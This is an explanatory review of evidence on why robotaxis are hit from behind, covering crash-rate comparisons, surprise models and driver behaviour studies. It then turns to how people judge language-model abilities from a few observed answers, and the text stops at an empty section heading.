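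By the end of June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. According to Waymo, its cars had been in 88 rear-end crashes that injured someone, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities would have had 169. That is 48% fewer, a difference that is now statistically significant. The gap was much larger for injury crashes at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. Waymo's rates imply about 182 injury crashes of all types, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes therefore made up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of human drivers', even though Waymo's cars had only about half as many rear-end crashes.

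These rear-end totals include both crashes in which the robotaxi hit another car and crashes in which another car hit the robotaxi. For human drivers the two should be about equal, so about 85 of the expected 169 would be hits from behind. If all 88 of Waymo's were hits from behind, its cars would have been hit about as often as human drivers are. If 13 of every 15 were, as in the IIHS study, the total would be about 76, roughly 10% below the human figure.

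Waymo also counts 34 rear-end crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, against an expected 57. Dividing these crashes the same way gives about 29 hits from behind for Waymo and about the same number for human drivers.

These calculations are rough because they apply the split from 15 earlier crashes to a much larger set. But they suggest that most of the 48% fall could come from robotaxis not running into other people. They also suggest that the 40% reduction in the IIHS study is more likely to be too large than too small.

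Waymo's injury figures may also be lower because some of its cars are empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 robotaxis that crashed without a driver had nobody in them. When another car runs into an empty robotaxi, the crash counts as an injury crash only if it hurts someone outside the robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk is a real benefit to the public. But a lower injury count doesn't show that fewer drivers misjudged the car in front.

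### Comparing cars without knowing their mileage

Most other companies do not publish the miles their cars drive without a driver, so researchers can't calculate comparable rates for them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS means "automated driving system"), avoids this problem with a method called *quasi-induced exposure*. The method is based on the assumption that cars are hit by others in proportion to how much they are on the road. If so, the number of times a fleet's cars are hit can stand in for its mileage. Dividing the number of times they hit someone by the number of times they are hit then measures how prone they are to hitting others.

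Human-driven cars in rear-end crashes hit the car in front as often as they are hit from behind, a ratio of 1. For driverless cars from all companies between 2021 and 2024, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one crash into the car in front for every eight times another car hit them from behind. The calculation covers only crashes that were serious by an objective test, such as an injury, an airbag going off or a vehicle needing a tow. Other definitions of a serious crash gave ratios between 0.077 and 0.150. The 2 and 13 crashes in the IIHS study give a similar ratio, 0.15.

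This supports the finding that driverless cars seldom run into others, but it can't show whether they are hit unusually often, because the method assumes they aren't. Jang points out that if driverless cars braked abruptly, for example, and were hit more often as a result, the method would overestimate how far they had driven, and the ratio would be too low. If they were hit twice as often per mile as human-driven cars, the corrected ratio would be about 0.24. They would still have a good record of not hitting others, but being hit that often would be a serious problem.

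Jang looked for signs of this bias by checking how often the cars were stationary at the moment of impact. In several other kinds of crash, driverless cars were stationary far more often than human-driven ones, but in rear-end crashes they were stationary less often (52% compared with 65%). Jang concludes that the data do not show the bias. However, the check is better suited to finding strange stops than strange braking, because a car that brakes hard for no obvious reason may be hit while it is still slowing down.

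Jang's work also gives some reason to be cautious about crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle hit the other in 26 crashes, but the model agreed in only seven of them. Jang thinks the companies' wording influenced the model, and used the contact records for the main result. Teoh and colleagues relied on the descriptions to classify crashes, but the three of them read the descriptions themselves and settled any disagreements together.

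### Which bumps count as crashes

The federal crash reports are filed under the Standing General Order, a 2021 rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment then set minimum damage levels for reporting that are closer to those for human drivers.

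In California and Texas, a crash without injuries normally has to cause $1,000 of damage before it counts for police reporting, and in Arizona the threshold was $300. Many drivers don't report crashes above the threshold either, for instance to avoid higher insurance premiums. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Self-driving car companies have more to lose than drivers do if they fail to report a crash.

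The reporting threshold matters especially for rear-end crashes. In the federal reports that Teoh and colleagues kept after removing duplicates and other unsuitable records, automated vehicles, including those with a safety driver on board, had 262 rear-end crashes. Only 53 were serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report to the police. The same was true of 14% of crashes of any type in which the automated vehicle had been standing still beforehand. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all these collisions with police records for human drivers would make robotaxis look far more likely to be hit than they are.

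The fall from 17.2 to 0.26 struck-from-behind crashes per million miles also doesn't show a 66-fold improvement, because the two rates cover different crashes. Goodall counted light bumps for both the test cars and the human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues left them out for both. Each comparison is reasonable in itself, but robotaxis could still be lightly bumped more often than human drivers without having serious crashes more often.

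Goodall describes an early example of such a mixed record, a 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd. It compared the test cars of Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, with the volunteers in the naturalistic study. When every bump was counted, Google's cars had about a third as many crashes overall (9.7 per million miles against 27.6) but more than twice as many hits from behind (7.1 against 2.7). That comparison didn't adjust for the volunteers' ages, but Goodall's did and also found that automated vehicles were hit from behind at a higher rate.

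The comparison also depends on Waymo raising its human figure for injury crashes to account for the 32% that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without this correction, the expected number of rear-end injury crashes would be about 115. Half of that is about 57, fewer than the 76 hits from behind that Waymo's cars may have had. The correction is sensible because Waymo has to report all of its own injury crashes, but the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo accepts that the true figure may vary from place to place.

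### Slow streets and different companies

Robotaxis and human drivers also use different roads. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers'. A hit from behind on a slow street is less likely to do enough damage to be reported, which would make Waymo's rate look better. But busy city streets give following drivers more chances to run into someone, as the naturalistic study showed, which would make the rate look worse. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage figures by speed limit, so they could not correct for either effect. Their human figures for San Francisco also included Oakland and surrounding areas, where Waymo's driverless cars mostly did not go. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to reflect the parts of each city that its cars use most.

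Results also vary between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate in the IIHS study was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. There were only 13 struck-from-behind crashes in all, too few for a useful comparison within each city.

Waymo's good record doesn't necessarily apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes of all types in San Francisco, including minor ones. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise's had 58.6 during its pilot programme and 63.9 in its later commercial service. The rates are based on about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, which took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023.

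Among the more serious driverless crashes in the IIHS study, rear-end crashes made up 17% of Cruise's and 30% of Waymo's. Cruise had proportionally more crashes of other kinds, such as side-on collisions. The researchers had no mileage for Cruise, so they couldn't tell whether its cars had fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Waymo's.

Outsiders also lack mileage data for companies still on the road, including Zoox, whose cars regulators investigated for sudden braking. When Jang left out the largest operator, the ratio of hitting to being hit was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45. The other companies' cars also seem to be hit more often than they hit others. Without their mileage, outsiders can't tell whether they are hit more often than human drivers would be on the same streets.

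## Do drivers near a self-driving car expect it to drive like a person?

A crash rate measures how often drivers run into self-driving cars, but not what those drivers expected. Some may have assumed the car would move as if a person were driving it, and reacted late when it stopped. Others may have seen that it was a robotaxi and come closer than they would to a human driver, trusting it to avoid a collision. Only the first group misread the car, because drivers who come closer to a robotaxi for this reason expect it to behave like a machine, often correctly.

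### Why an unexpected stop is harder to avoid

Drivers brake sooner when they already think the car ahead might stop. To study this, researchers need a measure of how unexpected an event is, and one such measure is *surprisal*. Three Waymo researchers, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, give the standard formula:

S(x) = −log P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability an observer gave event x before it happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Suppose a driver approaching an amber light gives the robotaxi ahead an even chance of stopping. If it stops, the surprisal is 1 bit. On an open road with a green light, the same driver might give a sudden stop one chance in a hundred, and the surprisal would be 6.6 bits, even if the car braked in exactly the same way. An engineer who knew that this model often stopped there would be less surprised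 than the driver.

*Bayesian surprise* measures how much an event changes what the observer believes. If P(M) is the probability of a hypothesis M before the event D, and P(M|D) is its probability afterwards, then Bayesian surprise is the sum over all hypotheses of

P(M|D) × log [P(M|D) / P(M)]

Suppose a driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the car ahead is about to stop, and its brake lights raise that to 70%. The Bayesian surprise is about 1.5 bits. An event can have high surprisal without changing any belief that matters. Any particular number plate is very unlikely, for example, but seeing it doesn't change how likely the driver thinks the car is to brake.

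Dinparastdjadid and colleagues applied these measures to real roads by comparing what vehicles did with the predictions of a model trained on recorded traffic, which estimated where each vehicle would be a moment later. In one example, a car stops abruptly halfway through a right turn and the car behind has to respond. A nearby Waymo vehicle recorded the event, but people were driving both cars, so human drivers can cause this kind of surprise too. Because the predictions came from the model and not from the driver behind, the method could show that a robotaxi's braking was unusual for traffic in general, but not what a particular driver expected.

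Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, propose how surprise affects reaction time. Their simulated driver keeps to a plan, such as following at a steady speed, and adds up evidence that the plan is turning out badly. Once the total reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan, which may be to brake or swerve. It also assumes that other vehicles will follow the norms of the road, such as staying in their lane, until they visibly break them. The researchers argue that people have to assume this, because a driver who prepared for everything other vehicles could physically do would be far too cautious.

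Some of the delay comes from the limits of perception, not from expectations. People judge that they are closing on a car partly by how fast it grows in their view, and at a distance this growth is too slow to notice. In one run at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds, the simulated driver needed 0.6 seconds to perceive that the car ahead was braking, but still stopped in time. The model came close to human behaviour in several kinds of near-collision, including one that the researchers had not used to tune it.

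In this invented example, two cars are travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph), with the second 1.5 seconds (20.1 metres) behind the first. The first car brakes to a stop, and the second driver reacts and brakes equally hard. Both cars travel the same distance while braking, so whether they collide depends on how far the second car travels before its driver brakes.

- If the driver reacts in 1.0 second, the car covers 13.4 metres before braking and stops 6.7 metres short of the car ahead.
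- If surprise delays the reaction to 1.7 seconds, the car covers 22.8 metres, which is 2.7 metres more than the gap. If both cars slow by 6 metres per second every second, it hits the stationary car at about 5.7 metres per second (13 mph).

If two cars are travelling at the same speed and brake equally hard, the driver behind stops in time only if their reaction time is shorter than the gap between the cars in seconds. A driver three seconds behind would have avoided the crash in both cases, however surprised they were. Expecting a human driver adds to the delay only if the robotaxi stops where a person would not, or gives less warning than a person would.

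### Stops with no visible reason

Early test cars sometimes stopped where other drivers would have kept going. Transport Topics' *It's No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can't Hear You* describes two crashes involving Waymo's small Firefly prototypes, less than a month apart in 2016, at the same intersection in Mountain View. Each time, the Firefly stopped before a right turn to give way to oncoming traffic and was hit from behind. "They're odd and that's why they get hit," a car-industry analyst told the magazine. The drivers behind may well have expected the Firefly to go. But they may also have been looking at the oncoming traffic, which would have made them brake late for any car that stopped.

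Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is a better-documented case. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that Zoox's cars braked suddenly and other road users ran into them. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that the company's driving system contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user (a category that includes motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians), and three caused an injury.

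Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles. According to the recall letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), a car might brake hard when a motorcyclist came up fast behind it or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Zoox had finished updating the fleet by November 2024, four months before it filed the recall. NHTSA closed the investigation after the company presented data showing the update had solved the problem.

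Zoox told NHTSA that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard", or wrongly predicted a collision. But surprise probably mattered too. Human drivers who see a motorcycle approaching fast from behind have good reason not to brake, and almost none would, so a rider would not expect the car ahead to brake.

Knowing that the car was a robotaxi would not have helped the rider much, though. People have no reason to expect a driverless car to brake because somebody is behind it, so only a rider who had heard of the defect could have allowed for it. Zoox removed the danger by changing the software, so other road users did not have to change their expectations.

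Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser at NHTSA, argues that such braking is a wider problem. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports her study of more than 200 crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars between December 2021 and November 2023. In nearly half of them, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, about twice the proportion for human drivers. Cummings attributes many of these crashes to *phantom braking*, in which the car brakes hard for something that isn't there, while companies tend to blame inattentive drivers.

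As with the Californian test cars, the high proportion of hits from behind is weak evidence by itself, and her findings on causes are more useful. According to Land Line, about half of the crashes involved a car detecting an object that wasn't there, while only 10% happened because a car missed a real one. The figures combine three companies, one of which has since stopped running robotaxis, so they don't show how often Waymo's current cars detect non-existent objects.

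Phantom braking is particularly hard to predict because drivers look beyond the car ahead for reasons it might stop, such as a red light or a queue. In Denver, the driver behind the Waymo might have seen the pedestrian, but when a car brakes for nothing, its brake lights are the only warning. Cummings advises people not to drive behind self-driving cars, and doubts that even careful drivers always leave a long enough gap. Someone who took her advice would be safer because they no longer expected the car to drive like a person, even though the braking would still be the machine's fault.

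### Taking advantage of a cautious car

Some drivers might come too close to a robotaxi because they know it is self-driving. The urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball made the best-known argument for this in a 2018 paper about pedestrians. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) summarises his argument: if a self-driving car always yields, the best strategy for everyone around it is to take any available gap.

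A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a driver gains b by going first and loses c in a collision, and p is the chance that the other car fails to yield. Going first is worthwhile when (1 − p) × b is greater than p × c. With a human driver in the other car, p might be small, but c is so large that going first is seldom worthwhile. If the driver is certain that a robotaxi will yield, p is zero and going first is always worthwhile.

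If this driver causes a crash, it may be because they trusted the self-driving car too much, as they would have been more cautious if they had thought a person was driving it.

Alhuraish and colleagues looked for this behaviour in recordings Waymo's cars had made of surrounding traffic. They found 706 occasions when a human driver cut in front of a Waymo and 3,172 when one cut in front of another human-driven car. At the moment a car cut in, the median gap between its back and the front of the car behind was 7.58 metres when the car behind was a Waymo and 9.57 metres when it was human-driven. When the researchers compared only cut-ins at similar speeds, the gap was still smaller for Waymos (7.51 against 9.25 metres).

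The effect is modest. Given one random cut-in of each kind, the one in front of the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time. Drivers also left the very shortest gaps less often in front of the Waymo:

| Gap on entering the lane | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 metres | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 metres or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

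Gaps under 5 metres were not more common in front of the Waymo, as they should have been if drivers were simply exploiting it, since drivers cutting in that closely most need the car behind to give way. The researchers suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking keeps gaps from becoming that small. This may be right, but then the gaps would partly reflect the Waymo's behaviour as well as the other driver's decisions.

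The paper offers two explanations for the shorter median gap. Drivers may deliberately take advantage of a car that won't resist, or they may have become used to its smooth braking and feel safe closer to it without thinking about why. As evidence that drivers do this deliberately, the paper reports that they closed on the Waymo faster. But it is inconsistent about which car was moving faster. If the car cutting in was faster, the gap behind it was growing, and a short gap would be less dangerous than it sounds.

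The recordings also have weaknesses. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the recordings with 2023 helicopter footage of driverless cars in Phoenix and found that Waymo's data contained too few short gaps and abrupt slowdowns. Waymo smooths the data before publishing it, and records its own car's position much more precisely than the positions of surrounding cars. The cut-in study compares gaps in front of the Waymo with gaps in front of those other cars, so this unequal precision could have affected the result.

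### Following a self-driving car

Cutting in shows how drivers behave in front of a robotaxi, but researchers also need to know how drivers follow one to explain why it gets hit from behind. They usually measure following by the time gap to the car ahead.

Yalda Rahmati and colleagues tested nine American drivers on a track in 2019. The drivers kept smaller gaps and drove more smoothly behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one, according to *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022). Nine people are too few to say much about drivers in general.

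Wen, Jian and He used Waymo's recordings from real roads instead. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, they compared 264 stretches of driving behind a Waymo with 1,376 behind a human-driven car. They sorted most of the following drivers into aggressive and non-aggressive groups, based on measures such as speed, braking and following distance. The last row of this table combines the two groups, weighting each group's average by its number of drivers.

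| Followers | Behind a Waymo | Behind a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggressive | 2.75 seconds (89 drivers) | 2.69 seconds (892 drivers) |
| Aggressive | 2.24 seconds (112 drivers) | 1.98 seconds (358 drivers) |
| Both groups | 2.46 seconds | 2.48 seconds |

Within each group, people left slightly more room behind the Waymo. But the researchers classed 56% of those following a Waymo as aggressive, compared with 29% of those following a human driver, so the average room people left was almost the same overall. We can't tell from these labels whether robotaxis make people drive aggressively, because the researchers based the labels on the same behaviour they were comparing and sorted the two sets of drivers separately.

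Other analyses of Waymo's recordings disagree. *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wen and colleagues found shorter time gaps and steadier driving behind Waymos. Another team found no significant difference, except that drivers came closer in congestion. Li and colleagues attribute the contradictions to small samples. They prepared a much larger set of recordings from test cars run by the ride-hailing company Lyft, with 29,449 stretches behind a self-driving car and 42,892 behind a human-driven one. Later researchers also disagree about what the earlier studies found. Alhuraish and colleagues cite both Rahmati's and Wen's work as evidence of less steady driving behind self-driving cars, the opposite of what Soni and Li report.

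Even if drivers clearly followed self-driving cars differently, that would not necessarily mean their expectations had changed. Lu, Tan and Zhang, in *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, also used Waymo's data and found that people drove more steadily behind self-driving cars but no more safely. They attribute the steadier driving mainly to the car in front, whose speed varied less. Such a car would be easier to follow even for a driver who didn't know it was automated.

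A simulator study of automated trucks shows another way to mistake a change in traffic for a change in drivers. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 63 people drove on a virtual motorway where automated trucks made up between 20% and 80% of the vehicles the simulator generated. As that proportion rose from 20% to 80%, the share of following time that people spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5% to 18.1%.

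The drivers' apparent caution around automation came from spending more of their time behind trucks (48% instead of 8%), where they generally left more room than behind cars. They followed each type of vehicle much as before. Because the trucks were 15 metres long as well as automated, the study can't show whether people were responding to the automation or the size. Older studies on real roads found that drivers followed large vehicles more closely than cars, so the difference may be reversed outside the simulator.

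### The same car with a different label

*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) reports a simulator experiment with 30 drivers that kept a car's behaviour the same and changed only what the drivers believed about it. This tested whether drivers respond to what they think a car is. Each driver was stuck behind a slow car on a two-lane road and had to decide whether to overtake before an oncoming car arrived.

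In one session, the researchers said the oncoming car was automated. In the other, an experimenter sat at a second steering wheel and pretended to drive it. A program controlled the car in both sessions, with the same speeds and distances, but the supposedly human-driven car had a visible driver and no roof sensor.

The label made no clear difference to the 3,438 decisions analysed, or to how long people took to decide. The estimated odds of overtaking were about 13% higher when people thought a human was driving, the opposite of what we would expect if people exploited self-driving cars. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% lower to 43% higher, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

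The task may not have been sensitive enough to reveal what drivers expected. The oncoming car was 240 or 280 metres away when it appeared. It sometimes braked hard for two seconds before speeding up again, but people were no more likely to overtake when it did, perhaps because they couldn't see it slow down from so far away. At that distance, they may have been judging speed and space without considering whether a person was driving.

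Mohammad and colleagues point out that in two earlier studies, people accepted shorter gaps in front of an automated car when researchers had told them how it behaved, while several studies that gave no such information found no difference. This would suggest that people treat a self-driving car like any other until somebody tells them it is especially safe.

One of the two studies was Soni and colleagues' field test in the Netherlands, and its results are less clear-cut than that. Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet public road and met a Toyota Prius several times. The same professional driver always drove the Prius, but for the "self-driving" runs the researchers added a fake roof sensor and a sticker, and he kept his hands low on the wheel.

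Each participant raised a hand as the Prius approached and lowered it at the last moment he would still have pulled out in front of it. The men accepted shorter gaps when the Prius looked self-driving, even before the researchers told them how it behaved. Half of them then read that the car avoided risks and predicted other drivers accurately, and their average gap fell further, from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. The gap hardly changed among those who read that the car could miss things in its surroundings.

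So the label alone had some effect here, but the men only signalled when they would go, without having to go. Most had worked or trained in science or engineering and may already have had ideas about what self-driving cars can do. The researchers had also shown them pictures of the car in both forms, which made the difference hard to miss. On an ordinary street, many drivers may not notice that the car ahead is automated.

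The men behaved differently only when the Prius would have to avoid a collision. They accepted shorter gaps in front of it and, after reading the favourable description, pulled in closer after overtaking it (1.3 seconds ahead instead of 1.7). When they followed it, they left no less room on average than with the human-driven version. Soni and colleagues suggest that people rely on the machine to keep a safe distance when it is behind them, but take responsibility themselves when they are behind it. The result for following distance is less certain, because the position sensors could be wrong by four metres, or over a quarter of a second at those speeds.

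### What the drivers believed

Few of these studies asked drivers what they expected the car to do. Most recorded gaps and speeds, then inferred a belief that would explain them. But a short gap could come from trust in the machine, impatience, or not noticing that the car was automated.

Averages can also hide real differences in belief. Soni and colleagues describe an experiment in China in which ten drivers followed an automated car. Those who believed in the technology followed it more closely than a human-driven car, those who distrusted it stayed further back, and neutral drivers followed both cars alike. With equal numbers of believers and sceptics, the average would have shown no change, even though most drivers had changed how they drove. In the Dutch test, about half the men left more room behind the "self-driving" Prius and half left less, but each man made so few runs that much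 of the variation could be chance.

People can also hold a belief about a self-driving car without acting on it. After the overtaking experiment, Mohammad and colleagues asked participants how sure they were that the automated and human-driven cars had behaved differently. The average answer was 3.1 out of 5, although the cars had behaved identically. The drivers seem to have had some idea of how an automated car drives, but that idea didn't noticeably affect when they overtook.

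A more direct test would stop the simulator just before the car ahead acts and ask the driver what that car will do next. If people gave the same answers for a robotaxi and a human-driven car, and were wrong more often about the robotaxi, that would show that they misread the robotaxi. To show that this error causes crashes, researchers would also need to measure how late the drivers braked.

Some drivers in front of a self-driving car do seem to treat it as a machine and count on it to give way. The evidence is weaker for drivers behind it, who have not so far been shown to follow it consistently differently from any other car. This could be because they expect it to drive like a person, or because they aren't thinking about who is driving at all. Either way, they would be poorly prepared for a stop that no human driver would make.

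## Do people judge an AI system's abilities as they would judge a person's?

In most of the driving studies, researchers recorded what people did and had to guess what those people expected. Researchers working on chatbots have asked people directly how likely a language model is to answer the next question correctly. People answer much as they would about another person. They assume that a model that can do something hard can also do something easier, but this assumption is less reliable for a machine than for a person.

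Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. Strong pupils solve 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 10%. If the new pupil solves a hard problem, the chance that he is strong rises from 50% to 86%, because strong pupils solve hard problems six times as often as weak ones. Solving an easy problem raises it only to 55%, because most weak pupils can do that too. A mistake is more informative on an easy problem than on a hard one. Failing a hard problem lowers the chance to 31%, while failing an easy one lowers it to 5%.

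In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this way of thinking the *ability model*. A person's chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with their ability θ and falls with the problem's difficulty δ. As problems get harder, it falls proportionally faster for less able people. Most modern school tests use models of this kind to estimate pupils' ability, so it is a sound way to judge people, at least within one subject.

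Judging a person's ability at one task by their performance on another works because people mostly find the same things hard. They learn arithmetic before calculus, and need it to do calculus. A language model learns both from the same text, in no such order, so it may get different problems wrong than people do. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business-school course in operations management but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Anyone who had judged it by the course would have expected it to count the letters correctly.

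People also seem slow to give up this assumption. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely correlated, and still expected this after seeing evidence against it.

### The human generalization function

A business owner might see a model summarise a few meetings well and have to decide whether to let it answer clients' emails. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise in this way. They describe it with a *human generalization function*, b(x | x′, f), which gives the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing it answer another question, x′.

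To measure this generalisation, the researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The difference between the two estimates shows how far the person generalised. The team collected 18,972 examples, using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, which covered subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

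When the researchers paired questions at random, people usually kept their first estimate, since few would think better of a model's arithmetic because it knew about a television sitcom. The team then trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and mostly asked about those. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT could tell them apart about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a prediction based only on whether the model being judged had answered the first question correctly. BERT could not have learned this pattern unless people generalised in broadly similar ways. It also predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

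Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to explain how a more capable model can serve people worse. Both can do arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind.

Suppose an engineer has 100 questions of each type. She tries the weaker model, sees that it can only do arithmetic, and gives it only the 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. She sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do any maths she needs, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 to her and a wrong one is worth −c, the weaker model is worth 100 and the stronger one 200 − 100c.

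| Cost of a wrong answer | Value of the weaker model | Value of the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | −300 |

The stronger model is the better choice only when a mistake does less harm than a right answer does good. Caution may not protect the engineer either. If a mistake does five times as much harm as a right answer does good, she should use the model only where she thinks it has at least a five in six chance of being right. But she has just watched it solve multivariable calculus, so she may well be more confident than that about single-variable calculus. A few trial questions would have shown her the problem, but she saw no reason to ask them.

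Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models on how well people's beliefs, as predicted by BERT, matched what each model got right and wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score (0.569 out of 1) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the lowest (0.466). When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, Alpaca had the highest score (0.392) and GPT-4 the lowest (0.379). They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it.

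The engineer's example shows that this can happen, but the scores are weak evidence that it does. The gap of 0.013 is small, and the researchers calculated it from 500 pairs of questions. When mistakes are weighted so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people would have been about the questions a model got wrong. People would have given either model roughly a 60% chance of getting those right. The score also doesn't reflect how many such questions there were. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, so it could still do less damage overall, even if people were slightly worse at predicting each mistake. Also, nobody in the study gave a model real work to do.

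### Hard for people, hard for ChatGPT?

Dreyfuss and Raux tested more directly whether people judge a machine's abilities by what humans find difficult. They gave adults online 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests, and measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the same problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. None of the human participants showed this pattern.

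Next, 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving various problems, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other, and accurate estimates earned a small bonus. People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, compared with 85% and 30% for a human. People therefore overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

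Expectations fell only half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. People may have treated it as only partly human, or they may simply have predicted its performance as they would that of someone who is very good at maths. The latter explanation is supported by a comparison within the second group, where the tenth of participants who thought most highly of the human test-takers gave them estimates very similar to those for ChatGPT.

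Each participant then saw how ChatGPT, or the person, had done on one other problem, and could revise an estimate. A success on a very hard problem raised people's opinion of ChatGPT more than a success on an easy one, by about 13 percentage points for an 80-point difference in difficulty. A failure on an easy problem lowered their opinion more than a failure on a hard one, but only by about 5 points for a 68-point difference. Raux told Zaino, in *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms*, that people overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes, though in this experiment the hard successes had the larger effect.

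These judgements would matter less if people corrected them with practice. In another experiment, 117 participants worked through 60 problems. They chose whether to give each one to a human or the AI, then learned whether the one they chose had got it right. Humans had a success rate of 78% on problems that were easy for people and 23% on hard ones, while the AI's was 66% on both. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

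After all 60 rounds, 34% of participants who had used a human-like AI, which had a name and appeared to type its answers, chose to give it every problem. Only 15% did so when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux explain this with the ability model, in which people who see the AI do better on hard problems infer that it must be better on easy ones too. But the mistake would not reduce the number of correct answers by much. Over ten easy and ten hard problems, the AI would get 13.2 right on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for humans alone. The researchers had also chosen the success rates to make over-use of the AI as likely as possible.

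### A stupid mistake and a useless answer

People can also underrate a machine because its mistakes look stupid. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, and Dewey explains whether to put the seat in the front or the back, or recommends a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but only the first is one a sensible person might give after mishearing the question.

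The researchers collected pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one much less reasonable. They showed the more reasonable mistakes to 451 current or expecting parents and the less reasonable ones to 454 others. Both groups came to trust Dewey less, but the drop was 75% larger among those who saw the less reasonable mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Few people in either group went on to use the chatbot, about six (1.3%) of those who saw the less reasonable mistakes and about fifteen (3.3%) of the others.

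If a human adviser had given the baby-food answer, it would suggest that she wasn't listening or didn't know her job. It meant much less coming from Dewey, because parents had rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful. The participants couldn't have known that, as they had seen only mistakes, so it was reasonable for them to lose some trust. But a parent who wants a car seat can see at once that an answer about baby food is wrong. People punished plausible mistakes less, even though those are harder to catch.

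The same may be true of systems that detect objects or people rather than hold conversations. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) suggests that people may forgive a system for missing someone who is far away or badly lit, but judge it more harshly for a miss they can't understand. A train operator who judged systems this way might choose one with many understandable misses over one with fewer misses that were harder to understand.

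### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

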